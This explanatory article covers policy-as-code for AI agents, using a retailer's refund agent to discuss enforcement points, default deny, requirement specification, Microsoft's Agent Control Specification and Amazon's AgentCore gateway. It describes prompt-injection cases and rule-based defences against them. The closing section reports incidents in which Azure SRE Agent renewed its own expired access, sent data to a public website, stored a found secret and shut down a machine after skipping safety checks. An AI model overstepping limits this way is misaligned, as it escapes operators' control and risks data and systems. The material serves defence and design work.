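# Policy-as-code for AI agents: specifying permissions and guardrails before deployment

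## AI agents, tool calls and policies written as code

Policy-as-code means writing rules about what a computer system may do in a form that a program can evaluate, and versioning and testing them like other software. Companies have long used it to control who may read a record or change a server, and some now apply it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until it finishes a task. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a named function with given arguments, such as a request to refund $120. Because the request exists as data before the function runs, a program can check it against the rules and refuse it if it breaks them.

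An online retailer's customer-service agent might have three tools, which let it look up orders, issue refunds and send email. This agent is modest compared with those that write and run software, but written rules are still worth having because it handles money and reads text written by strangers.

### The agent loop

Suppose a customer writes that a $120 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for the money back. The retailer's application sends the model the customer's message, the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each tool with the arguments it accepts. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The model has no connection to the order database, so the application extracts the function name and order number, runs the query itself and sends the whole conversation back to the model with the result added. The model then outputs a request to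 refund $120 on that order, and the application passes this to the payment system and returns the confirmation to the model. Next, the model outputs a request to send an email, and the application sends it. When the model's output contains no tool call, the loop ends and the customer sees the final text.

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same tool-use cycle in five steps, and its examples include refunds for lost orders. Every refund therefore passes through ordinary code that the retailer controls, and that code can check the refund before any money moves.

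Some tools are exceptions because they run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic, for example, executes web searches and sandboxed code itself, and a developer usually sees such a call only after it has run. A retailer can choose whether to give its agent one of these tools, but the retailer's code cannot inspect each call before it runs.

The agent's reply to the customer is a larger exception, because it can do harm without a tool call. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six tasks from the support desk of an e-commerce company, and in most of them the harm comes from what the agent writes. In one, a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue credits. A wrong reply confirms the credit anyway. In another, the customer demands far more than the agent may offer, and a wrong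 reply promises the refund or claims that Finance has the request. A rule on the refund tool catches neither reply, because the agent never calls the tool. A model can affect databases and payments only through tool calls, but its replies reach customers without one unless the company routes them through a tool as well. Even then, a program has to work out what the reply promises.

### Four ways to constrain an agent

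*trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade agents' runs, features a refund agent much like the retailer's, with eight duties. For example, the agent must verify the customer's identity before acting on an order, refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised and tell the customer only what its observations support. A retailer can try to make an agent meet duties like these through training, prompt instructions, a model-based guardrail or symbolic rules.

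Training changes the model itself, making some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely, without guaranteeing either. It has the widest reach of the four because it affects how honest the model's replies are as well as which tools it chooses. The model's provider does most of the training and doesn't know this retailer's refund limits.

The retailer can put those limits in the prompt and change them in minutes, but compliance is still left to the model. τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates retail and airline customer service, gives every agent the full written policy as its system prompt and awards nothing for a run that breaks it, even if the customer got what they wanted. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) still documents policy violations on the benchmark, including one in a retail task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) denies that prompt-level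 control implements a policy at all. That is a strict use of the word "policy", but it is reasonable because, with a prompt alone, nothing evaluates the proposed action before it runs.

Prompts are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows text placed in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. At the retailer, a customer could write in the delivery notes that staff have already agreed to refund every order on the account. When the agent looks up the order, it reads the note in the same stream of text as the retailer's instructions.

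The post's title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this attack because a database engine can keep commands separate from values. A language model has no such internal separation and only predicts the next token, so David C expects that prompt injection may never go away in the same way. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data as data, makes an attack less likely to succeed. The post therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain as much as they would from direct access to the agent's tools, and to focus on deterministic limits on the agent's actions.

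A model-based guardrail uses a classifier or a second language model to check incoming text, proposed tool calls or draft replies. It can judge matters that are hard to define formally, such as whether an email is insulting or promises something the retailer never offered. But it can also refuse a legitimate refund or allow a fraudulent one. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) describes such guardrails as often inadequate for security-critical uses because they offer no formal guarantee. A guardrail that reads the same delivery notes as the agent may also be fooled by the same injection. Every decision also consumes tokens, which adds to running costs. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which compares language-model checks with logical rules, describes the model's results as encouraging. However, the model received tidied facts, explicit policy guidance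 and a fixed answer format, so the result is weak evidence of how a guardrail would perform on raw conversations.

Symbolic rules leave the decision to program logic, which always gives the same answer for the same input. In simplified notation, a rule for the retailer might look like this:

```
allow refund
  if order.customer == verified_customer
  and amount <= order.paid - order.already_refunded
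```

The wording of the delivery notes does not change the outcome of that comparison. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each proposed call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language built for machine-checkable proofs. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, agents built on five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the check and none with it. When the agent was also told which rule had blocked it, the check did not significantly change the share of legitimate tasks completed. The models were small, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably break fewer rules without the check. The check should stop forbidden calls from any model, because it runs before a call is executed and does not rely on the model to follow the rules.

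That zero is relative to the written policy, however. On another benchmark, DTap, the same system cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%, measured as the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal was achieved. Some of the remaining attacks may succeed because rules cannot stop an attacker who wants something the rules permit. *ToolGuardian* treats its rules as an executable specification and does not claim to prove that they are complete. If the retailer forgets to write that an order qualifies for a refund only within 30 days, the engine will approve a refund on a five-year-old order every time.

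### Enforcement points, policy engines and three old principles

Applying a rule takes an enforcement point, which holds an action until it receives a decision, and a policy engine, which evaluates the rules and returns that decision. In the retailer's system, a few lines of code around the refund function can serve as the enforcement point. They send the engine the tool's name, the amount, the order record and the verified customer's identity, and call the payment system only if the engine approves the refund. Because the enforcement point and the engine are separate, the retailer can change a refund limit without changing the payment code, and one set of rules can govern both the agent and the human staff.

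The engine can evaluate only the facts it receives, so their source matters. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. The checks use facts from actual tool results and the user's messages, never the model's own claims, so an agent can't pass a check by wrongly asserting that it has verified the customer.

The design is over fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried about a malicious user with legitimate access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

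Anderson compared GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, with these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this limit did not apply when the operating system did work for the program, such as reading or writing files. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

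The three requirements for a reference monitor apply to agents with little change. An agent that can edit its own rule file breaks the first, and a second route to the payment system that skips the check breaks the second. A language model acting as the guardrail fails the third, since nobody can test its behaviour exhaustively. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* similarly distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent itself calls the policy engine and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where every action must pass through the engine before it can run. Voluntary compliance is closer to an instruction in the prompt than to a reference monitor.

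Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, three of which recur throughout the work on agents. One is default deny, which they call fail-safe defaults and credit to E. Glaser. It means that the system refuses anything no rule allows. They argue that a mistake in a rule granting permission tends to block something legitimate, which users soon notice, while a mistake in a rule forbidding something tends to let it through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose the retailer adds a tool that issues store credit and forgets to write a rule for it. Under default deny, the agent can't use the tool until someone notices and adds a rule. Without default deny, the agent could issue unlimited credit from the day the tool is added.

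Least privilege gives a program only the permissions its task needs, which limits the damage from an error or an attack. The refund tool, for example, needs a credential that can return money for existing orders but not pay new recipients. Complete mediation requires a check on every relevant action, with no way around it, so Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval. The engine should allow the $120 refund once but reject an identical request a minute later, because the customer has already received the money.

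Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, argue for applying both to agents. Complete mediation may be easier for agents than for operating systems, because most of an agent's actions already pass through one loop, whereas the references an operating system must check are spread throughout it.

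Languages for writing such rules also predate agents. In 2003, the standards body OASIS ratified the first version of XACML, an access-control language in XML whose architecture separates making a decision from enforcing it. XACML policies were long and hard to read, so Pablo Giambiagi of the software company Axiomatics designed ALFA, a lighter notation that maps directly onto XACML and first appeared in 2012. The open-source engine Open Policy Agent uses Rego, which descends from Datalog, a logic language for querying data. Rego works on JSON, the format commonly used for models' tool calls. Amazon's Cedar is a more recent language for application permissions, and Mondl and Maisel chose it for their agent policies.

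### When a rule is written and when it applies

Developers can write runtime controls before deployment. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) assigns the choice of tools, least-privilege scoping and sandboxing to a design-time layer, and policy checks and approvals to a runtime layer. This sensibly sorts controls by when they take effect, but leaves open when they are written. A retailer, for example, can write a refund limit months before launch, even though it takes effect at runtime, on every call. *NOMOS* similarly compiles the policy in advance, then decides on each call within microseconds, without a language model. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that a policy which depends on earlier steps can only be enforced at runtime. A cap of two refunds per customer per month is such a policy because the engine has to count earlier refunds, but the retailer can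 still set the cap before deployment.

Some early design decisions remove the need for a check. OpenAI advises developers not to let the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. For example, if the customer has selected an order on the website, code can supply the order number to the refund function. The agent then cannot refund the wrong order, because it doesn't choose the order number.

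Design-time specification means fixing the rules, tools and credentials before the agent first acts, even though the rules apply while it runs. A retrofit adds controls to an agent whose tools, credentials and data paths are already fixed. Anderson wrote that unless designers build security in from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". That was a panel's judgement on the operating systems of 1972. Agents are easier to retrofit in one respect, because the loop offers an obvious place to add a check later. But the loop does not help with a credential that five other services share by then, or with a refund tool that accepts any order number.

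Early rules also have a drawback, because the people who write them have not yet seen the agent at work. Zhang and colleagues argue that static, hand-maintained policies soon become inadequate because an agent's plans shift with each new fact. Saltzer and Schroeder already thought that provisions for changing permissions mattered at least as much as the initial statement of them. A retailer that waits six months to write its rules will know far better which refunds its customers ask for. The case for specifying first therefore depends on what the retailer would gain by it and what it would lose by waiting.

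## Turning requirements into rules a program can check

Suppose the retailer's first draft of a refund policy is "refund sensibly", written in the system prompt. A language model will act on that instruction in some way, but a policy engine can't evaluate it and an auditor can't check the log against it, because it doesn't define a sensible refund. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call a requirement verifiable if someone with the policy and a record of the agent's actions could prove that the actions complied.

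The retailer first lists its tools and the harm each can do, then collects requirements from law, contracts and a hazard analysis. It rewords each requirement so that compliance can be proved from a log, and sets aside any that a program can't check.

Researchers who test agents rarely write safety requirements as rules a program can check. Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, searched arXiv for benchmarks from January 2022 to March 2026 that test the security or safety of tool-calling agents. Keyword filters left 413 papers. GPT-5-nano, which had agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100, removed 112 that proposed no benchmark. The researchers inspected the other 301 by hand and kept 80. Of these, 49 give the agent no safety requirements, and another 19 give only a goal whose key word is undefined, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Together these make up 85% of the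 benchmarks. Five state verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, two state them only for single tasks, and five give too little information to classify.

Unstated rules can also contradict each other. In CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for agents that manage customer relations, one task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead qualifies, while another requires it to answer almost the same question. Hong and colleagues planned to write verifiable policies for 20 such benchmarks by working backwards from the expected answers, but gave up because conflicts like this were common. A retailer that tries to infer its refund rules from six months of past decisions could have the same problem.

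The 85% describes what researchers choose to measure. Companies may well do better, since many already have a refund manual for their human staff.

### Listing the tools and the harm each can do

The retailer's order lookup exposes names, addresses and purchases, and brings text written by strangers into the agent's context. The refund tool moves money. The email tool can send private data or false promises outside the company.

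Some harms occur only when an agent combines two tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's coworkers. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as designed. The retailer's agent could likewise look up one customer's address and email it to another customer, so the list should include pairs of tools where one reads private data and the other sends messages.

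Doshi and colleagues find such cases with an adapted form of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. The developers list everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, and what each of them values. They turn each value into a possible loss, look for behaviour that could cause it, and write a requirement for every loss that matters enough. For example, people invited to a meeting value timely notice, so the calendar agent must "promptly notify" them of changes. A log can't show whether a notice was prompt, so the final specification requires one email to every attendee directly after each change to an event.

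STPA also has a checklist for single actions, which *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies to software built on machine learning. An action can be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The retailer's agent might fail to refund a customer who is owed money, or refund the wrong order. It might pay before the returned item reaches the warehouse, or before checking who is asking. It might keep refunding the same order, or stop halfway, with the confirmation email sent but the payment failed.

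The method can produce an unwieldy number of results. For a simple application that recommends hiking trails, Hong, Timperley and Kästner identified 20 groups of affected people, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. A language model kept the cost low, at under $2 for the hazards, and helped merge the hazards into 50 under human supervision. The researchers still warn that the analysis soon becomes unmanageable, and that developers without safety training may rely on the model and do the analysis superficially.

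Hong, She and colleagues later ran the same tool, with GPT-5, on an assistant for electronic medical records and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They drew a random 4%, or 205, and sorted these into ten clusters of similar text. A model then consolidated each cluster, which left 77. The researchers drew 20 of those at random, split the compound ones to get 43 single requirements, and removed five duplicates, leaving 38. Random sampling suits a study that measures what share of requirements a program can enforce, because choosing by hand could bias the result. It would be reckless in a hospital, because a requirement that prevents a fatal dose may be among the 96% discarded unread. A company would do better to merge duplicates across the whole set, as in the trail example, and then rank the remaining requirements by severity.

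### Requirements from contracts and law

Contracts and law add requirements that a hazard analysis may miss. The retailer's contract with its payment company may require refunds to go back to the card used for the purchase. EU consumer law gives online shoppers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases without giving a reason, so a rule that allows refunds only for damaged goods would be illegal, even though a program could check it.

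Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Under its third paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, which develops the system, must identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market or into service. The provider can build measures into the system before putting it on the market, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement, or do both. For instance, a vendor of software that screens job applicants could build in a hold on every rejection until a person releases it, and specify before the software goes on the market that the employer must assign a trained reviewer.

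These are measures for human oversight, and the article doesn't require anyone to write policy as code. A recital to the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes closer by stating that the measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in operational constraints that the system itself cannot override.

The high-risk obligations do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. An amending regulation now in force, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date for AI embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, and most were still under development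 in October. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but its vendor and the retailer can still divide the work in the same way. The vendor could make the refund tool check who owns an order, and the retailer could choose the refund limit and the staff who approve exceptions.

### Restating "refund sensibly"

When the retailer's managers discuss what they mean by "sensibly", they might arrive at something like this:

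| What the managers mean | Rule a program can check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the right person | The order belongs to the verified customer, and the money returns to the payment method used | Login, order and payment records |
| Don't pay too much | The amount is at most what the customer paid, minus earlier refunds | Payment records |
| Don't accept very old claims | The courier delivered the order no more than 30 days ago | Delivery record |
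| Ask someone about large sums | Above $100, a staff member has approved this order and amount | Approval record |
| Make sure the customer agrees | The customer has confirmed this order and amount on the website | Record of the click |
| Refund only real damage | None yet | A photo, perhaps |
| Refuse politely | None | The text of the reply |

The figures in a rule are business decisions, and a programmer who has to invent them is setting company policy. The customer's consent needs an equally exact definition. *LEANGUARD* includes a retail product exchange in which text injected into a tool's output tells the agent to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The system blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. A confirmation counts only if it comes through a trusted screen, and it can be used only once,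 for the exact exchange shown.

A rule that restates a requirement literally can be worse than no rule. In *NOMOS*, a model turned a retail policy into rules, and its first version of the duty to authenticate the user banned every tool until authentication had succeeded. The ban included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get started. If the retailer's agent identifies customers through the order lookup, the rule has to name refunds and emails as the actions that must wait for authentication.

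Hong, She and colleagues sort checkable rules into six types. API validation compares a call's arguments with stored records, which covers the first three rows of the table. A schema constraint rejects any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the user. With user confirmation, ordinary code displays the question and waits for the user's answer, so consent never depends on the model's judgment. A response template replaces the model's wording with fixed text, such as a refund notice that takes its amount from the payment record. Temporal logic governs the order of events, for example by blocking refunds until an identity check succeeds. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go, and could keep one customer's address out of an email to another.

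### How many requirements a program can decide

In their second study, Hong and colleagues asked how many requirements these six types could enforce. Only seven of the 80 benchmarks stated verifiable requirements, and the researchers dropped the two whose rules apply to single tasks. Four of the remaining five test customer-service agents, so the researchers chose the most widely used of those, τ²-bench, and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for cars. They treated each sentence in the two benchmarks' policies as a candidate requirement.

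The third domain was MedAgentBench, a benchmark for the medical-records assistant. It had no policy, so the researchers wrote one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools, and the other 38 came from the hazard analysis. The researchers then removed candidate requirements that only gave information or that no agent behaviour could fulfil. In the medical policy, they also removed those that were infeasible with the available tools. They classified the rest by hand and discussed the borderline cases.

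| Policy | Candidates | In scope | Enforceable | Share of enforceable rules that API validation covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 120 | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 | 47% |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 | |

Symbolic rules could enforce 93 (74%) of the requirements in scope. Only five of these, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control. The other 88 needed just a comparison with a record, a format check, a confirmation screen or a fixed message.

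The share that needs history depends partly on where a system keeps its facts. If the retailer's application stores "identity verified" in the customer's session, a refund rule can read that value. If the fact appears only in the log, the rule has to search earlier events. The *LEANGUARD* policies for τ²-bench check the history, and 411 of the 1,702 calls they stopped lacked a required earlier step, usually authenticating the customer or reading the record first. These figures count calls across retail, airline and telecom tasks, so they don't contradict the five in 93, but they suggest that rules about order matter more in operation than their number implies.

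Hong and colleagues regard 74% as a conservative lower bound, because other techniques might enforce more. But the figure is probably too high for a company that starts from a vague instruction such as "refund sensibly". The study included two of its three policies because their authors had already written verifiable rules. A model wrote the third, a medical policy, and a hospital might write quite different rules. "Enforceable" also means only that a program could check the rule if somebody supplied the facts. Ten of the 34 medical rules needed expertise the researchers lacked, such as the appropriate dosage units for different drugs, so they left these out when they later tested the rules on running agents.

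### Requirements that resist, and what to trade for them

The remaining 33 requirements fall into four kinds. One kind concerns persona and style, such as staying neutral or, at the retailer, refusing politely. Another forbids hallucination, so the agent may state only what the user or a tool has supplied. A response template can guarantee this for a single message, but not for a whole conversation.

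A third kind of requirement prescribes a procedure. The airline agent in τ²-bench, for example, must obtain the user's details before the details of the trip. Temporal logic can express rules about order, such as requiring an identity check before a refund. The airline rule is probably harder to check, because the agent can ask for trip details in any words and at any point in the conversation, while an identity check is a tool call that leaves a definite event in the log.

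The last kind sounds precise but takes common sense to apply. Under the same airline policy, the agent should not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, but someone still has to judge what counts as an explicit request.

A company can leave all four kinds to a model-based guardrail and accept some errors, or it can replace a requirement with one that a program can check. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the airline booking between sub-agents that work in sequence, one for the user's details and one for the trip. This is stricter than the original requirement and means rebuilding the agent. For compensation, they suggest a weaker rule that blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". The agent could still offer money in conversation and tell the customer what to type. The rule is also too strict in one respect, since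 a customer who writes "I want my money back" gets nothing. A "request a refund" button on the order page would serve the retailer better, because a click leaves a record that needs no interpretation.

The managers' wish to refund only real damage calls for a similar trade-off. No program can tell whether the $120 coffee grinder arrived broken or the customer dropped it. If the rule requires a photo, the program can confirm only that the customer sent one. A strict substitute is to have staff approve every damage claim, which costs wages and makes honest customers wait. A weaker one is to let the agent refund up to $50 per customer per year without proof and send all other claims, including the one for the grinder, to staff. A dishonest customer could then take $50 a year, a risk the retailer knows about before launch.

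When writing a rule, it is easy to overlook the effect of making it stricter than the written policy. Two of the 45 rules in the *LEANGUARD* policies are stricter than the benchmark's text, and they accounted for 164 of the 1,702 stopped calls. Nearly a tenth of the refusals therefore enforced something the written policy did not require.

### Agents with too many uses to list

All of this depends on someone being able to list what the agent will do. An assistant that can open any website and run any command has far more uses than anyone could write rules for in advance. This shows in the benchmarks, where none of the 55 for general-purpose agents has verifiable rules for the whole agent. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and limit their method to agents built for a specific task. But a narrow job doesn't guarantee such rules, since only five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific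 agents have them.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. The files contained 1,361 policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or place conditions on an action. Models extracted and labelled the statements, and people verified a sample of 100. Software could observe compliance with 83% of the policies from file contents, a single event such as a command, or a sequence of events. However, only 26.4% of these observable policies include all the details a rule would need. A ban on pushing code directly to the main branch does, but an instruction to run the full test suite before committing leaves out which command runs the tests. A fixed set of rules could therefore cover only about 300 of the 1,361 policies.

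That seriously limits rules written for every project at once, but it matters much less for rules written for a particular project. Another 64.2% of the observable policies lack only facts about the project, and a developer who knows the code could supply many of those facts before the agent starts. Just 9.4% depend on the task at hand, such as a ban on updating dependencies without approval. Zheng and colleagues have the agent fill in such details, under rules loaded earlier that it cannot weaken. They rely on those earlier rules for safety and treat the agent's own rules as an aid to compliance, since a compromised agent could write useless ones. The developers' lists may still be incomplete, because an instruction file contains only what somebody thought to write down.

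Another option is to write separate rules for each task, but Hong and colleagues doubt that this suits most deployments. Either users must state a precise policy with every request, which few will do, or a model must write the policy, which brings back the unreliability the rules were meant to remove.

The retailer can avoid most of this difficulty by limiting its agent to one job and three tools. If the retailer added a web browser, the agent could log in to the payment company's site and issue a refund there, where the refund tool's rules would not apply.

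## Choosing where the rules are enforced

A refund rule protects the retailer only if a program checks every refund against it. The check can run inside the refund tool, in a hook of the agent framework (the software library that runs the agent's loop), or at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The operating-system sandbox around the agent and the limits on the credentials it uses with other services can also block an action.

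| Place | What it can see | What it misses | Who maintains it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The arguments and the tool's own records | What the agent read or did elsewhere | The team that owns the tool | The tool returns an error. If nobody wrote the check, only the accounts reveal it |
| Framework hook | Messages, replies, tool calls and results | Code that runs outside the loop | The agent's developers | The agent's log records an error. A hook that nobody switched on leaves no trace |
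| Gateway | The user's identity, the tool's name and the arguments | Replies to customers, and calls that take another route | A central platform or security team | The gateway returns a refusal. An outage stops every tool at once |
| Sandbox | Files, processes and network addresses | Whether a permitted connection serves the task | The infrastructure team | A connection or file access fails. A sandbox that is too open gives no warning |
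| Credentials | The identity and permissions behind a request | Whether a permitted action is right this time | Whoever administers the payment or cloud account | The service refuses permission. An overly broad credential simply works |

### Checks in the tool and in the framework

The refund tool has the most reliable data. In a single database transaction, it can compare the requested amount with what the customer paid and record the new refund. A gateway has to read those figures slightly earlier, so two identical requests arriving together could both pass before either refund appears in the records. The tool also applies its rules to every caller, including staff and other programs. However, it can't detect that the agent has just read a delivery note full of instructions.

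A hook is a function that the framework runs at set points in the loop, such as just before a tool call. It can see the whole conversation and can hold back a reply to the customer, which never passes through a tool or a gateway. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a loan assistant has a tool for approving small loans, but one of its hooks has a list of allowed tools that omits that tool.

The loan assistant's hooks run in the same process as the agent, which is a weakness. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification*, a brief from a firewall vendor, points out that a compromised agent process can ignore its own policy file. A more ordinary danger is that a developer installs the enforcement software but forgets to load any policies. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes an earlier version of the company's agent governance toolkit that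 by default allowed every action in this case, while the dashboard still showed the agent as governed.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Each framework has its own kind of hook, so a company that uses several frameworks has to rewrite the same rule for each. Microsoft launched the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026 to avoid this. ACS is open-source software that standardises the points at which a hook calls a policy engine, the data it sends and the responses it can receive. A configuration file called the manifest links each point to a rule, which developers can write in a language such as Rego.

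ACS has eight interception points. `agent_startup` comes before a session begins and `agent_shutdown` before it closes. Between them, `input` covers the customer's message, `pre_model_call` covers everything the model is about to read, and `post_model_call` covers the model's response before the application acts on it. `pre_tool_call` and `post_tool_call` come before and after each tool call, and `output` covers the final reply. At the retailer, a rule at `pre_tool_call` could stop a refund, one at `post_tool_call` could remove a stranger's address from a lookup before the model reads it, and one at `output` could catch a reply that promises store credit.

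At each point, the application running the agent (the host) sends ACS a description of the situation, and ACS turns it into a standard JSON document for the policy engine. For the refund on the broken coffee grinder, a simplified version might be:

```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": { "kind": "tool_args",
                     "value": { "order": "A1001", "amount": 120 } },
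  "snapshot": { "verified_customer": "C77", "approved_by": null },
  "annotations": { "injection_score": 0.08 },
  "tool": { "name": "issue_refund", "clearance": "internal" }
}
```

The `policy_target` is the item to be judged, and the `snapshot` holds any other information the host has about the session. The `annotations` can carry results from a classifier or a language model, so a symbolic rule can use a guardrail's score as evidence, though the score can be wrong.

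ACS stores nothing between calls. If a rule depends on earlier refunds or a manager's approval, the host has to include those facts in the snapshot each time. Omitting one can be dangerous because, in Rego, a condition that refers to a missing field does not hold. For example, a rule that blocks refunds on accounts marked as suspicious will not fire if the host omits the mark.

The launch version has four verdicts. `allow` lets the action proceed, `warn` lets it proceed but records a warning, `deny` blocks it, and `escalate` sends it to a person. A rule can also redact part of the content. The current preview, documented in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, makes redaction a fifth verdict, `transform`, which replaces the original content with an altered version. The host must block an escalated action if no approver is available.

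ACS fails closed, meaning that it returns `deny` when ACS itself fails. The denial carries a reason code that rules may not use, so developers can tell a fault from a refusal. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* has the reader break an email agent by pointing the manifest at a tool name that doesn't exist, and ACS blocks the call. ACS also blocks the call if the manifest is malformed or the policy engine crashes.

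A system can fail closed without using default deny. The tutorial's email rule starts from `allow` and refuses only addresses ending in `@example.net`, so a message to any other outside domain goes through. That is fine for a lesson in redaction and blocking, but a retailer that copied it would allow nearly every email while the engine was working, even though the system would block all email if the engine crashed.

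The retailer also has to decide what should happen after a block at each point. Failing closed before a refund makes the customer wait, which is better than paying the wrong person. After the refund, a block is too late to stop the payment, and if the agent sees only an error at `post_tool_call`, it may try to pay again. The refund tool therefore has to detect repeated requests. A failure at `output` would leave the customer with no answer, so the application needs a fixed message to send instead.

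None of this helps if the host never consults ACS or ignores its verdict.

### A refund through Amazon's gateway

Amazon's AgentCore Gateway puts the check in a separate service. It handles tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for this design with the example of an online retailer's customer-service agent that might refund too much or look up the wrong customer.

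Before calling any tool, the agent requests a list of tools from the gateway and presents a token that identifies the user. The gateway leaves out any tool that the policy would refuse whatever the arguments, such as a tool for changing prices that no rule lets this user call. To find these tools, it evaluates the rules with the known facts filled in and the arguments left open. The refund tool stays on the list if the policy could allow even one possible refund.

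Hiding tools mostly saves the agent from wasting steps on calls that can't succeed. The gateway protects against forbidden calls by checking each one separately. AWS says that hiding tools removes "an entire class of risk", because a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know about. That is too strong, since text injected into a delivery note could name a hidden tool, though the gateway would still refuse the call.

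When the agent requests the $120 refund, the request can first pass through an interceptor, a function that the retailer writes. According to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an Amazon post, an interceptor can add facts to the request or replace the user's token with a narrower credential. The policy engine then evaluates the resulting request. It takes the user's identity from the token, which the model can't alter, and the order number and amount from the model's request.

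If no rule permits the refund, the gateway denies the call by default and sends the agent an error with that reason. If a rule permits it, the gateway calls the tool using its own service identity. A second interceptor can filter the result before it reaches the agent.

This arrangement works well for a rule such as "no refund above $500", because the request includes the refund amount. It works less well for "no more than the customer paid", because the request includes the order number but not the price paid. The retailer would have to write an interceptor that fetches the order, or leave that rule in the refund tool.

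The gateway also has gaps that are easy to miss. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that policies cover only MCP tools. MCP servers can also offer documents and data as "resources", which the gateway always lets through, so the retailer shouldn't publish its customer list as one. In `LOG_ONLY` mode, the gateway records what it would have decided but blocks nothing, which is useful for testing but easy to leave on. AWS's *Authorization for the default gateway and target created by the AgentCore CLI* describes a default setup that lets the gateway's service identity run every function in Lambda, Amazon's service for running code. The retailer should limit this permission to its three tools.

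### When the agent can write its own code

Rules on tool calls cover much less of what an agent can do once it can run code. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent writes and runs code to investigate and fix problems in companies' cloud systems. In August 2026, after the agent had been in production for a year, Microsoft described four incidents that had changed its design, none of which involved an attacker.

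When the agent's GitHub access expired during an early test, it worked out the login procedure from its own source code, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for reuse. Another time, it had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test image to a public text-recognition website. It also found a customer's password or key in a code repository and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it. In another case, it shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of the five required safety checks. The logging service had failed, and the agent relied on its memory of a similar case in which shutting down had been safe.

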